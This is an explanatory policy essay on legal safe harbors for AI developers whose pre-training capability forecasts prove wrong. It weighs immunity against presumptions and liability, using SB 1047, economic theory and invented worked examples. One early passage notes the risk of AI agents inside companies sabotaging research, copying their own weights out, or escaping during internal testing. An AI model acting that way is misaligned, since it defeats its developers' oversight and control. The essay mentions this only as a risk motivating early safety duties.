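# Safe harbors for AI developers who follow approved capability forecasting procedures

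## Capability forecasts before training and what a safe harbor is

A safe harbor for capability forecasting is a possible legal rule that would protect developers of advanced AI models from penalties for wrong forecasts, provided that they had followed an approved forecasting procedure and kept records to prove it. Before training a new model, a developer would predict what the model will be able to do, and that forecast would determine which safety duties apply during training.

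### Training runs and capability tests

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes training as an optimization problem in which the computer repeatedly compares the model's output with the correct output and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk.

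During the main training run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run continues. After the main run comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, even though fine-tuning typically used only about 1% as much compute as the main run when they wrote. A forecast based only on the size of the main run can therefore miss abilities added afterwards with relatively little compute.

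Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, either with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) or by red-teaming, in which experts probe for a particular ability. Success on a test shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on ability. Results can also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the most out of a model. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps, only after the release of the language model GPT-3, and that performance on many tasks then rose unexpectedly.

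### The timing problem

A natural way to write a safety rule is to set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. A model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards than one that cannot, regardless of what either cost to train. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore concludes that definitions based on capability make it difficult to regulate a model's development, though they still work between the end of training and release.

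Some risks arise before a model is released. Heim and Koessler include theft among them, since a thief who copies the weights can use the model without its developer's safeguards. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* adds misuse by insiders, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out. Some of this could happen during training, so the duties that address these risks, chiefly securing the weights and limiting internal use, have to be in place by then. A test just before release comes too late for these duties, but many proposals put their main test there. For example, the framework under review in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) centers on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards and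 testing.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by tying duties to training compute, which developers can estimate before a run and outsiders can verify afterwards, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10²⁶. But compute is only a crude proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, want them mainly as a first filter, with capability thresholds helping to decide which safeguards a model finally needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays four ways in which a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or spending more computation when the model answers. The last adds no training compute. Heavy duties based on compute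 alone would therefore burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Testing checkpoints also helps, but it has limits. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to identify milder abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, test for them, and stop if the model shows them. This assumes that the milder abilities appear early enough, in both time and compute, for testers to catch them before the dangerous one emerges. A checkpoint also lacks any post-training still to come. And some duties take too long to fulfil for a developer to wait for a positive checkpoint test before starting. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, observes that the highest of RAND's five security levels is technically and organisationally difficult to reach and could require AI companies to change how they work considerably.

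A forecast could fill this gap. Belfield lists things a company could tell its government before a large training run, including the expected capability level and whether it will approach any risk threshold. Officials could check the forecast against the planned compute, duration and data, which should be consistent with one another, and check it again once the model exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a template policy called the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. Under it, the developer uses scaling laws (regularities that link compute to performance) to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes a forecasting duty.

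### Forecast misses, and who should pay for them

Sources disagree about how far such forecasts can be trusted. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scaling laws let regulators predict roughly what kind of advance a training run will bring, but limits this claim to the years when progress came mostly from larger main runs. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risk, denies in its *NTIA response* (2024) that any method can reliably determine a model's capabilities before training, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman calling the exercise a "fun guessing game". Both can be right, because general performance may rise smoothly with compute while the particular ability a law covers arrives early. Heim and Koessler judged capability forecasts "highly unreliable" in 2024 because forecasters disagreed so much with one another, which is a reason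 for doubt but does not measure how wrong the forecasts were.

A forecast miss occurs when a finished model has a capability that its developer predicted it would not have. Suppose a developer predicts in January that its next model will stay below the threshold for serious help with cyberattacks, and trains it under ordinary security. In July, the finished model passes the test for that capability. For some of those six months, the developer had a model well worth stealing but only the security meant for a less capable one. Predicting a capability that never appears also costs money, but it does not count as a forecast miss.

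The definition is hard to apply if a user finds a prompting trick two years later that lifts the model over the threshold. Arguably, the model had the ability all along and the developer missed it. A workable law would have to specify how much elicitation counts and after what point new elicitation no longer counts.

The case for a penalty is that a forecast of "below the threshold" spares the developer expensive security and restrictions on its own staff, while much of the danger from a wrong one falls on other people. Without a penalty for misses, the developer always has a reason to forecast "below the threshold". Chan sees the same asymmetry in a related scheme, since underestimating a model's capabilities may do society more harm than overestimating them. But he also notes that penalizing underestimates more heavily may create strong incentives to overestimate. If every developer forecast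 danger for every run, the forecasts would carry no information and the law would again treat all large models alike.

A penalty based only on outcomes can punish an honest, careful developer as if it had never tried to forecast well. Suppose a developer's probabilities are exactly right, and it forecasts "below the threshold" only when the chance of crossing it is 10% or less. It makes ten such forecasts, covering five dangerous abilities for each of two models. If each forecast carries the full 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the developer did nothing careless.

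This fear arose in California over SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety. Under an early version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in its model, with a margin for later modifications. Lengerich, a critic of the bill, thought this made wrong forecasts a crime: "If you get your future prediction wrong, you might go to jail." *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives a milder reading, in which a developer who had been wrong in good faith had 30 days to report the error and cease operations until it complied with the duties it had skipped, and then faced no penalty. This reading is more convincing, because perjury ordinarily requires knowing that the statement is false. But the developer would still have to show its good faith to people who already knew how the forecast had turned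 out. With an approved procedure, it would know beforehand what it had to show.

### What a safe harbor protects, and how strongly

In law, a safe harbor protects anyone who meets stated conditions from a penalty or liability. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls it the carrot of AI policy: immunity in exchange for precautions such as outside audits and public disclosures. The stick is the ordinary lawsuit, and the net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy recommended safe harbors alongside new liability rules, according to *Liability Rules and Standards* by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

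A safe harbor can offer one of four levels of protection when a regulator seeks to fine a developer for an incorrect forecast and the developer responds that it followed the approved procedure.

Full immunity ends the case at that point. The regulator can still try to prove that the developer did not meet the conditions or that an exception applies, but proving ordinary carelessness would not help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this type of immunity for developers certified by licensed private bodies, against lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. A developer loses the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

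An affirmative defense requires more work from the developer. The regulator must first prove that there was a forecast, that the model has the ability, and whatever else the statute requires. The developer must then prove that it followed the procedure. If it does, the claim fails even though the regulator proved its case. The regulator can respond only by challenging the developer's proof, for instance by showing that someone wrote up the records afterwards. In practice, the distinction between an affirmative defense and immunity can be unclear, because a statute may grant immunity and still make the developer prove that it qualifies.

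Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a developer who complied took reasonable care, unless the other side proves otherwise. The regulator might do so with messages showing that the developer's own engineers expected the ability, or with evidence that everyone in the field knew the procedure failed for models of that kind. The private-governance paper treats this as a fallback. The presumption could apply to harms above some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or to every claim, though the paper concedes that some companies might then decline to take part.

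Under the weakest form of safe harbor, a court may weigh compliance as evidence. The regulator has no presumption to overcome and only needs to persuade the court on the record as a whole. A statute that offered only this would add little, because companies in ordinary negligence cases can already cite their adherence to industry standards as evidence of due care.

How much a safe harbor helps depends on what the law punishes. If the law fines a developer for careless forecasting, a presumption of reasonable care helps a developer a lot. If it fines every miss regardless of care, only immunity or an affirmative defense would help. Protection also depends on who is suing. The private-governance proposal covers lawsuits over users' misuse, but it does not cover statutory liability or lawsuits over harm from a developer's internal use of its own model. It therefore would not protect a developer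 from a statutory fine for a forecast miss, or from a lawsuit over a model that escaped during internal testing, which is the sort of accident that early duties exist to prevent.

### Where the proposal stands

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the idea in exactly these terms. No law in force is known to punish a developer merely because its capability forecast proved wrong, although a bill that would do so may have been overlooked. The idea is best understood as a design option built from parts that already exist separately.

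The closest published proposal is Chan's, in which a regulator builds new tests for a model, describes them to the developer without letting it run them, asks for a yes-or-no prediction on each, and compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance evidently does not understand the model well, and the regulator may ask for more testing or block release. Chan also suggests grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as its accuracy, which comes close to rewarding a sound procedure. However, the developer makes these predictions about a model that already exists. An online proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, would make approval depend on similar predictions and raises the possibility of repeating the test at regular checkpoints.

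Like the safe harbor idea, the proposal in Abaluck (2026), *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, relies on forecasts made before the danger arises, but developers would not make them. AI evaluators run by an outside agency would read each company's code, training runs and research notes and estimate the probability of specified disasters. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause. Companies would be penalized for hiding information but not for wrong forecasts, so they would not need a safe harbor to protect them from liability for forecasting errors.

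Among bills, the early version of SB 1047 came closest to attaching consequences to a developer's own prediction. Its May 2024 text also covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of a 10²⁶-FLOP model of that year. The final text replaced that test with a $100 million cost floor, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Two other bills offer models for conditional protection, though neither concerns forecasts. The RISE Act of 2025 (text at Congress.wiki) would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability for errors by their products, and California's SB 813 provides for designated auditors of AI risk. The whole approach also has opponents. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June 2026 has no blanket safe harbor and relies on liability for severe harms to back up its other obligations. The institute calls that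 liability the hardest part of the framework to specify.

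## How the protection would work, and the theory for and against it

A forecasting safe harbor would have to borrow its clauses from existing protections in other fields. One simple model is E-Verify, a federal service that more than a million employers use each year to check whether new employees may legally work in the US. *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) explains that an employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to have been ineligible. A safe harbor for forecasts would excuse errors in the same way. But an employer only queries a government database, while an AI developer would produce the forecast itself, with its own staff and data. The developer therefore has many more chances to bias the forecast, and most of the clauses exist for that reason.

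*Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* describes the drafting technique, in which a statute combines a vague default standard with definite outcomes for some fact patterns. The default might be a duty to forecast with reasonable care. A harsher default would fine developers, say, $50 million for every forecast that proved wrong, however careful they had been.

### The clauses

A developer would qualify by registering a planned training run with the regulator and agreeing to test the finished model. Without the agreement to test, it could avoid discovering errors in its forecast by not testing the model.

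Each forecast would cover one capability, measured on one named test with a stated amount of elicitation. A forecast about cyberattacks would give no protection if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens. The clause also needs a cutoff date for new elicitation. A prompting trick discovered after that date would still trigger the safety duties, but the developer would not be held responsible for the inaccurate forecast.

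The developer would file its forecast before training starts, since otherwise it could wait for early results and write the forecast to match. To protect trade secrets, it could keep the detailed records and file only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from them. If anyone later edited the records, their hash would no longer match the one on file.

The approved procedure would specify how many smaller models to train and at what sizes, which test to run on them, which curves the developer may fit, and how to calculate the uncertainty. It would also have to specify which number to compare with the threshold, such as the central estimate or the upper end of the interval. Suppose duties begin at a score of 50%. One forecast is 44%, with a 90% interval from 34% to 54%, and another is 38%, with an interval from 30% to 46%. Both central estimates are below the threshold, but a cautious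 procedure would treat only the second forecast as below it, because the upper end of that interval is also under 50%.

Training takes months, and a checkpoint test may contradict the forecast before it ends. The developer would then have to file a new forecast within a few days. Without this requirement, it could still rely in March on a January forecast that its own tests had contradicted in February. The developer would also have to report promptly if the finished model scored above the threshold.

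The law waives penalties for the period in which a wrong forecast led the developer to reasonably believe that the safety duties did not apply. Under the most important clause, those duties begin as soon as the developer learns that the forecast was wrong. If they include strong security for the weights and the developer does not have it yet, the developer has to pause the run or take the weights offline until it does. If it carries on, it can be fined for breaching the duties, despite the safe harbor.

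This is a long list of conditions, whereas Goldman's *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities* recommends few formalities, a short text, no vague qualifiers, quick resolution and sanctions for bogus claims. One of his case studies is Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It has no prerequisites, and its key provision is 26 words long. A forecasting safe harbor would have to be much longer, because it would protect developers in return for following approved procedures, and the regulator would need to know that they had followed them.

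### How a developer would lose the protection

Goldman also wants a precise description of the state of mind that forfeits protection. A developer should lose protection if it knew its forecast was wrong, but it is hard to say what a company with thousands of employees knew, since at least one of them will usually have predicted the actual outcome. The exclusion could cover only the people who signed the forecast or supplied its data, and it could define knowledge as a test result or written estimate that put the model above the threshold. If it also covered what the developer "should have known", it would bring back the ordinary negligence case that the safe harbor was meant to avoid.

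The second exclusion is selective reporting. A developer that trains eight small models and reports only the five with the lowest scores has nominally followed a procedure, but its forecast is unreliable. The same problem arises if it tries several tests, prompts or curves and reports the most convenient. The remedy is to require the developer either to make these choices before it sees the results or to report everything it tried.

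The developer would also lose the protection if it changed the training plan without disclosing the change. A forecast for one run is a poor guide to another with different data or much heavier post-training. The clause should allow small changes, and it can allow much larger changes in compute than in data. If scores rise by 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds only about 2 points, while adding a large collection of solved hacking exercises might add far more.

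The developer holds the records, so it would have to prove that it followed the approved forecasting procedure, while the regulator would have to prove that an exclusion applies.

### An invented case, decided three ways

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Extra duties apply to models that score 50% or more on a suite of cyberattack tasks. The approved procedure requires five smaller runs, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, and they give the following scores.

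| Training compute of the small run (FLOP) | Score on the cyber suite |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 11.3% |
| 3 × 10²³ | 12.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 17.0% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 19.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 25.3% |

A straight line fitted to these scores by least squares rises 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 38% at 10²⁷ FLOP. The usual formula for the line's uncertainty gives a 90% interval of about 30% to 46%. The whole interval is below 50%, so training starts under ordinary security. Halfway through the run, a checkpoint test raises the forecast for the finished model to 52%, and the finished model scores 55%.

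The first case is a developer that followed every step and reported at the checkpoint. Its original forecast was wrong, but it keeps the protection and pays no fine. The extra duties have applied since the checkpoint, when its updated forecast put the model two points above the threshold, and the developer could not lawfully have finished the run without meeting them. The public still carried some risk during the first half of the run, when the developer had only ordinary security. Lawmakers should acknowledge in the statute that the safe harbor allows this risk.

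The result also suggests a flaw in the procedure. If a straight line had been the right curve, the chance of a score of 55% or more would have been below 1%, so it is more likely that the line was wrong. Whoever approved the procedure should review the missed forecast, even though nobody is held liable for it.

Suppose the developer skipped the largest of the small runs, which would have used 1% of the main run's compute, but did everything else properly, including the report at the checkpoint. The four remaining scores give a forecast of 33%, with an interval of roughly 23% to 44%. The missing run would have raised the forecast by about 5 points, but the whole interval would still have been below 50%. The developer can therefore argue that skipping the run made no difference, because it would have trained under ordinary security anyway.

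The argument that skipping a run was harmless has some merit, because anyone can do the run later and check, which is true of few procedural failures. But if the law accepted this argument, every developer could skip the run, wait to see whether its forecast missed, and only then pay for the run. So the developer should lose the full protection. A regulator might reasonably reduce the fine if a later run confirmed that the omission was harmless, or excuse a developer that had reported the gap in its original filing, for instance after a hardware failure.

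The third developer did all five runs and then fitted several curves. Suppose the procedure allows three: a straight line, an S-shaped logistic curve and an exponential. The developer has to name one in advance or report every curve it tries. On the scores in the table, they give very different answers at 10²⁷ FLOP:

- the straight line gives 38%
- the logistic curve gives 47%
- the exponential gives 56%

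The developer filed the 38% estimate and left out the others. It loses the protection because it reported selectively, and perhaps also because it knew of a written estimate above the threshold.

Its forecast is identical to that of the developer that followed every step, which had named the straight line in advance. One pays nothing and the other pays $50 million, and the only difference between them is that one looked at two more curves and hid them. The verdict is right, but it depends on punishing the hiding. If the law punished the looking, careful companies would stop fitting extra curves, and nobody would have seen the 56%. A better procedure would require all three curves from everyone and treat a wide disagreement between them as a reason for an earlier checkpoint test. (How well any such curve predicts real models is a matter for experiment.)

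### What the protection does to incentives

Suppose a developer using its own informal method has a 30% chance of a miss, and the approved procedure cuts this to 20%. If the law fines every miss $50 million, the procedure lowers the developer's expected fine from $15 million to $10 million. On its own, the procedure is therefore worth at most $5 million to the developer, who will not use it if it costs $8 million.

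Under the safe harbor, a developer that follows the procedure pays no fine for a miss. Its expected fine falls from $15 million to zero, so following the procedure is worth up to $15 million to the developer. It is worth less if the developer might lose the protection in a dispute over its records. The main argument for the safe harbor is that more developers will adopt the procedure.

But the safe harbor can also remove the financial incentive to run useful checks that the procedure does not list. An extra check, such as testing the small models with better prompts, might cost $1 million and cut the chance of a miss from 20% to 15%. Under a $50 million fine for every miss, the check reduces expected fines by 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, so the developer runs it. Under the safe harbor, the fine is already zero, so the check saves nothing and the developer drops it. Even a developer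 that isn't cynical can end up box-ticking this way, simply by comparing costs and benefits.

Whether the safe harbor reduces misses depends on how many developers would have used the procedure without it. Suppose the procedure would cost ten developers $2 million, $4 million and so on up to $20 million, and the extra check works only alongside the procedure. Under a fine for every miss, the procedure and check together are worth $6.5 million to each developer after paying for the check, so three developers adopt both, and the expected number of misses among the ten is 2.55. Under the safe harbor, seven adopt the procedure and none adds the check, but expected misses still fall to 2.3 because more developers use the procedure.

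If the procedure is cheap, the safe harbor increases expected misses instead of reducing them. If it costs every developer $4 million, all ten adopt it and add the check even without protection, which gives 1.5 expected misses. The safe harbor raises that to 2. A regulator should therefore find out what the procedure costs before offering protection, because if developers would follow it anyway, the safe harbor only makes them less careful.

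If the procedure lacks a useful check, the certifier (the body that approves the procedure) can add it, but only after learning of it. Developers are likely to invent most of the useful checks, and a developer with full immunity gains nothing from inventing one. It might even prefer that the certifier never learn of a new check, since a longer procedure costs more to follow.

### Paying for luck or paying for effort

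The economic theory behind the first effect begins with Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). Holmström studied an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and sees only a result that depends partly on luck. Paying by results makes the worker try harder, but it also makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. He showed that the best contract uses any further evidence that adds information about effort to what the result already shows. If the result adds no such information to the other evidence, the contract should ignore the result.

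A forecast miss is weak evidence that a developer skipped the extra check. Misses happen 20% of the time without the check and 15% of the time with it. If half of all developers that follow the procedure also run the check, a miss raises the chance that the developer skipped it only from 50% to 57%. Fining the developer $50 million on that evidence would mostly punish bad luck. Dated records of what the developer did are much better evidence, and Holmström's result supports using them.

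It does not support ignoring the miss altogether unless the records show everything relevant about the developer's effort. If some useful work goes unrecorded, the miss is still slightly informative, since 57% is more than 50%. The case for full immunity is therefore weaker when the records are less complete.

Holmström's argument for protecting workers from bad luck also depends on their dislike of risk. A company that can pay for a 10²⁷-FLOP run can probably absorb a $50 million fine, so protecting it from bad luck is worth less than protecting an employee. The argument is stronger for small developers, and stronger still if the law threatens individual managers, as critics of SB 1047 feared.

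### Combining a required procedure with liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways a government can control risks, setting rules in advance and making people pay for the harm they cause. His 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that each fails in a different way. A regulator setting rules does not know how risky each company is, so it sets the same standard for all. Under liability, a company knows its own risk but takes too little care, because victims may never sue it or because it could not pay for all the harm.

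The mathematics is short. A company spends *x* on care, which gives it a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x)·h.

If victims sue with probability *q*, and the company has assets of *y*, liability leads it to minimize

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

instead. Whenever *q* is below 1 or the harm is greater than the assets, the company takes too little care. But a riskier company will still generally take more care than a safer one, up to the point where the harm exceeds its assets. A uniform standard cannot produce that difference.

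The 1983 working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* shows that combining the two is usually best. Riskier companies do more than the standard requires because they fear having to pay damages. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares safer companies needless expense.

In a hypothetical example, one developer could cause $49 million of harm and another $289 million. Each can reduce its chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*) by spending *x* million dollars. A developer that causes harm has to pay for it 81% of the time.

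| Arrangement | Spending on care: safer developer, riskier developer | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $6m, $16m | $46.0m |
| One standard of $12m for both, no liability | $12m, $12m | $50.0m |
| Standard of $6m, with liability | $6m, $14.3m | $46.2m |
| Standard of $6m, compliance ends liability | $6m, $6m | $60.3m |

The last row, a safe harbor with an easy procedure, is the worst of the four. The riskier developer cuts its spending from $14.3 million to $6 million because it has nothing more to gain. A law that grants immunity therefore needs a stricter procedure than a law that keeps liability alongside the procedure. Lawmakers may be tempted to do the opposite and pair immunity with an easy procedure to attract more companies.

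The same model contains the best defense of full immunity. If victims collect only 25% of the time in this example, even the riskier developer would spend just $7.5 million out of fear of liability. The best policy is then a standard of $12 million for both developers. Adding liability to that standard has no effect, so nothing is lost by removing it. This could be true of catastrophic harms from AI, which may be too large for any company to pay for and too hard to trace to a particular AI model.

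It is less true of a fine for a forecast miss. Testers can find the miss in the finished model, they know whose model it is, and the developer has the money. The fine may be far smaller than the harm, but the developer can expect to pay it. The extra check from the earlier example pays whenever the expected cost of a miss is above $20 million, and a $50 million fine clears that easily. A safe harbor from the fine therefore gives up a working incentive. (In Shavell's model companies also have to meet the standard before they may operate at all, whereas a safe harbor is optional, so the comparison is not exact.)

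The safe harbor can also correct for a fine that is lower than the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss costs the public $150 million. Cutting the chance of a miss from 30% to 20% is then worth $15 million to society. The safe harbor makes that cut worth the same $15 million to the developer, while the $50 million fine alone makes it worth only $5 million. But raising the fine to $150 million would have the same effect and also keep the extra check. This argument for the safe harbor therefore depends on some reason the law cannot raise the fine that far, such as a limit on what smaller developers can pay.

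### Uncertain courts

One reason might be that courts make mistakes. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson considered companies that do not know how much care a court will later demand, and so may take too little or too much. They found that a safety requirement set in advance can correct a shortfall, and that it should be lower than the ideal level of care when liability also applies. This supports an approved procedure, since a developer would know beforehand at least part of what a court will look for. But, like Shavell, they keep liability in place and treat the requirement as a minimum.

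Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) go further towards protection in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. They argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, so companies may give up activities that would have benefited society more than the companies. In some situations they would let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability entirely, and in others only reduce the penalty. This argument supports a forecasting safe harbor only if society gains more from another frontier model than its developer does, which is disputed. Someone who thinks developers already build such models too fast will see the lost activity as a benefit. Even on that view, protection might lead a developer to forecast more honestly, but the case for it would have to rest on something other than enabling more training runs.

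### Detailed rules and general standards

A safe harbor turns part of a general standard, "forecast with reasonable care", into a detailed rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as law whose content courts set afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but it is easier for people to learn and for courts to apply. It therefore makes most sense for conduct that happens often and in much the same way each time.

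Frontier training runs are a poor fit for approved procedures. Only a few companies do them, each run differs from the last, and a procedure that suited last year's models may not suit this year's, so the cost of writing a good procedure would be spread over few runs. On the other hand, each run is expensive, and the safety duties have to begin before any court could say what reasonable care required. Developers deciding whether to buy better security would get little help from a standard that courts define two years later.

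Kaplow also distinguishes when a rule is set from how complex it is. A rule can be complicated and still be fixed in advance, so an approved procedure does not have to be crude. For example, it could set different numbers of small runs for different kinds of models. That would handle more cases correctly, but the text would be longer and there would be more arguments about which category a model belongs to.

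In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the same choice for frontier AI as a whole. They favor starting with broad principles, under close supervision, and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn more. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they quickly go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Their advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that they can cope with uncertainty about what the rules require. The first assumption is a reason to worry about a safe harbor that rewards only listed practices. If the second is right, the certainty that a safe harbor offers is worth less than its supporters think.

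They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. That suggests a compromise in which developers propose their own procedures and the certifier approves them one by one. This would use the developers' knowledge, but developers could also build weaknesses into their procedures.

### Drawing people to the line

Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, has studied how people behave around safe harbors. Her article *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016) defines a safe harbor as a description of conduct that always complies with the law, and a "sure shipwreck" as a description of conduct that always breaks it. Both leave all other conduct to a general standard. *convergence versus bunching* (2015), a short notice of the article, mentions her example of lobbyists who buy coffee for officials.

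Suppose a law makes spending up to $10 always acceptable. A lobbyist who would have spent $4 can spend more without worrying, and one who would have spent $15 has a reason to spend less. Both end up spending $10. Now suppose the law instead makes spending more than $10 always illegal. The lobbyist who would have spent $15 cuts back to just under the limit, but the one who would have spent $4 probably doesn't spend more, because even $9 might not be acceptable.

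A safe harbor for forecasts would lead careless developers to improve until they met the approved procedure, but it would also lead careful developers to do no more than the procedure requires. A "sure shipwreck" would list failures that always breach the legal standard, such as filing no forecast or hiding a small run, and courts would judge everything else by reasonable care. This would set a minimum for careless developers without assuring careful ones that the minimum is enough. In the invented figures, the developer might still pay for the $1 million check. But a developer that met the minimum would not know whether a court would find its forecast careful enough, so it would get less of the certainty that a safe harbor is supposed to provide.

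Real rules have had this effect. In 2004, the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special-education policies would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to the University of Texas School of Law. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The figures alone do not prove that the policy caused the whole decline, but the share is unlikely to have stopped so close to 8.5% by chance. The example also illustrates the argument in Morse's *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) that a safe harbor can harm people outside it, especially when an intermediary treats its boundary as the limit of what is legal.

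AI developers could run into the same trouble with insurers, investors and cloud companies. A safe harbor would not forbid a developer from using a better forecasting method than the approved one. But if an insurer covered only developers that used the approved procedure, a developer with a better method would have to drop it or pay for both. If developers outside the safe harbor were fined for every miss, it would also have to pay for its mistakes, while developers using the worse, approved method would not.

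### When the developer knows where the procedure fails

The hardest objection is that a developer may know something relevant that the certifier does not. Suppose its engineers learned from an earlier project that a certain kind of post-training greatly improves the cyber skills of large models but does nothing for those of small ones. The five small runs will not show this effect, even when carried out exactly as prescribed. The procedure gives 38%, and the developer receives protection for filing that figure even though its engineers expect something above 50%.

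*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: differences in knowledge about risk between companies and the authorities, the chance that a company cannot pay, the chance that nobody sues it, and administrative costs. Where companies know much more about a risk than the authorities do, liability has an advantage because it gives companies a reason to use that knowledge. A safe harbor removes that reason in the cases where their knowledge would help most.

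An optional safe harbor may also attract mostly developers that expect their forecasts to be wrong. Suppose that the fine for a miss is $50 million, and that following the procedure costs $10 million and, for simplicity, does not change anyone's chance of a miss. A developer that privately puts its chance at 80% expects to pay $40 million in fines, so it would join, while one that puts its chance at 5% expects to pay only $2.5 million and would stay out. Making the procedure compulsory would stop this self-selection, but it would not make developers disclose the flaws they know of in the procedure.

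One reply is to impose a residual duty of good faith, which would require the developer to follow the procedure and also disclose any result or written estimate that points above the threshold. The exclusion for knowledge already penalizes some developers that stay silent, and a duty to disclose would cover more of them. The regulator could enforce this duty fairly cheaply. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that examining conduct only after harm has occurred saves money, which allows a closer examination. If 20% of forecasts miss, a regulator that reads internal messages only after a miss has one fifth as many cases to read. However, it will overlook developers that hid what they knew but whose forecasts happened not to miss.

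The weakness of a good-faith duty is that it gives people a reason to stay ignorant of problems with a forecast. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may stop asking about them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. A law could reduce the temptation by requiring a few named engineers to file their own estimates beside the official one. A high estimate would burden the company less if it led only to an earlier checkpoint test, and not to the full safety duties. It would still be some burden, so the estimates would probably lean low.

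Another reply is to protect the developer only partly. Suppose a developer that followed the procedure pays half the usual fine, or $25 million. The $1 million check now saves it 5% of that, or $1.25 million, so the check is worth doing again. With the check, following the procedure is worth $10.25 million to the developer, less than under full protection but more than under the ordinary fine. At least 40% of the fine has to remain at risk for this check to be worth its cost. A more expensive check would require a larger share, and the regulator will rarely know the right figure because it depends on checks nobody has thought of yet.

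Partial protection also gives developers some reason to disclose what they privately know. A developer whose engineers expect its forecast to miss still saves money by warning the regulator and avoiding the miss, if the resulting duties cost less than the fine it expects to pay. The drawback is that honest developers whose forecasts miss are fined along with dishonest ones.

If following an approved procedure creates a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity, the regulator can still prove that a particular developer was careless. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, an American court did not accept common practice as proof of reasonable care. It held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because the radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Skipping a $1 million check that would have cut the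 chance of a serious miss by a quarter seems similar to going without the radio.

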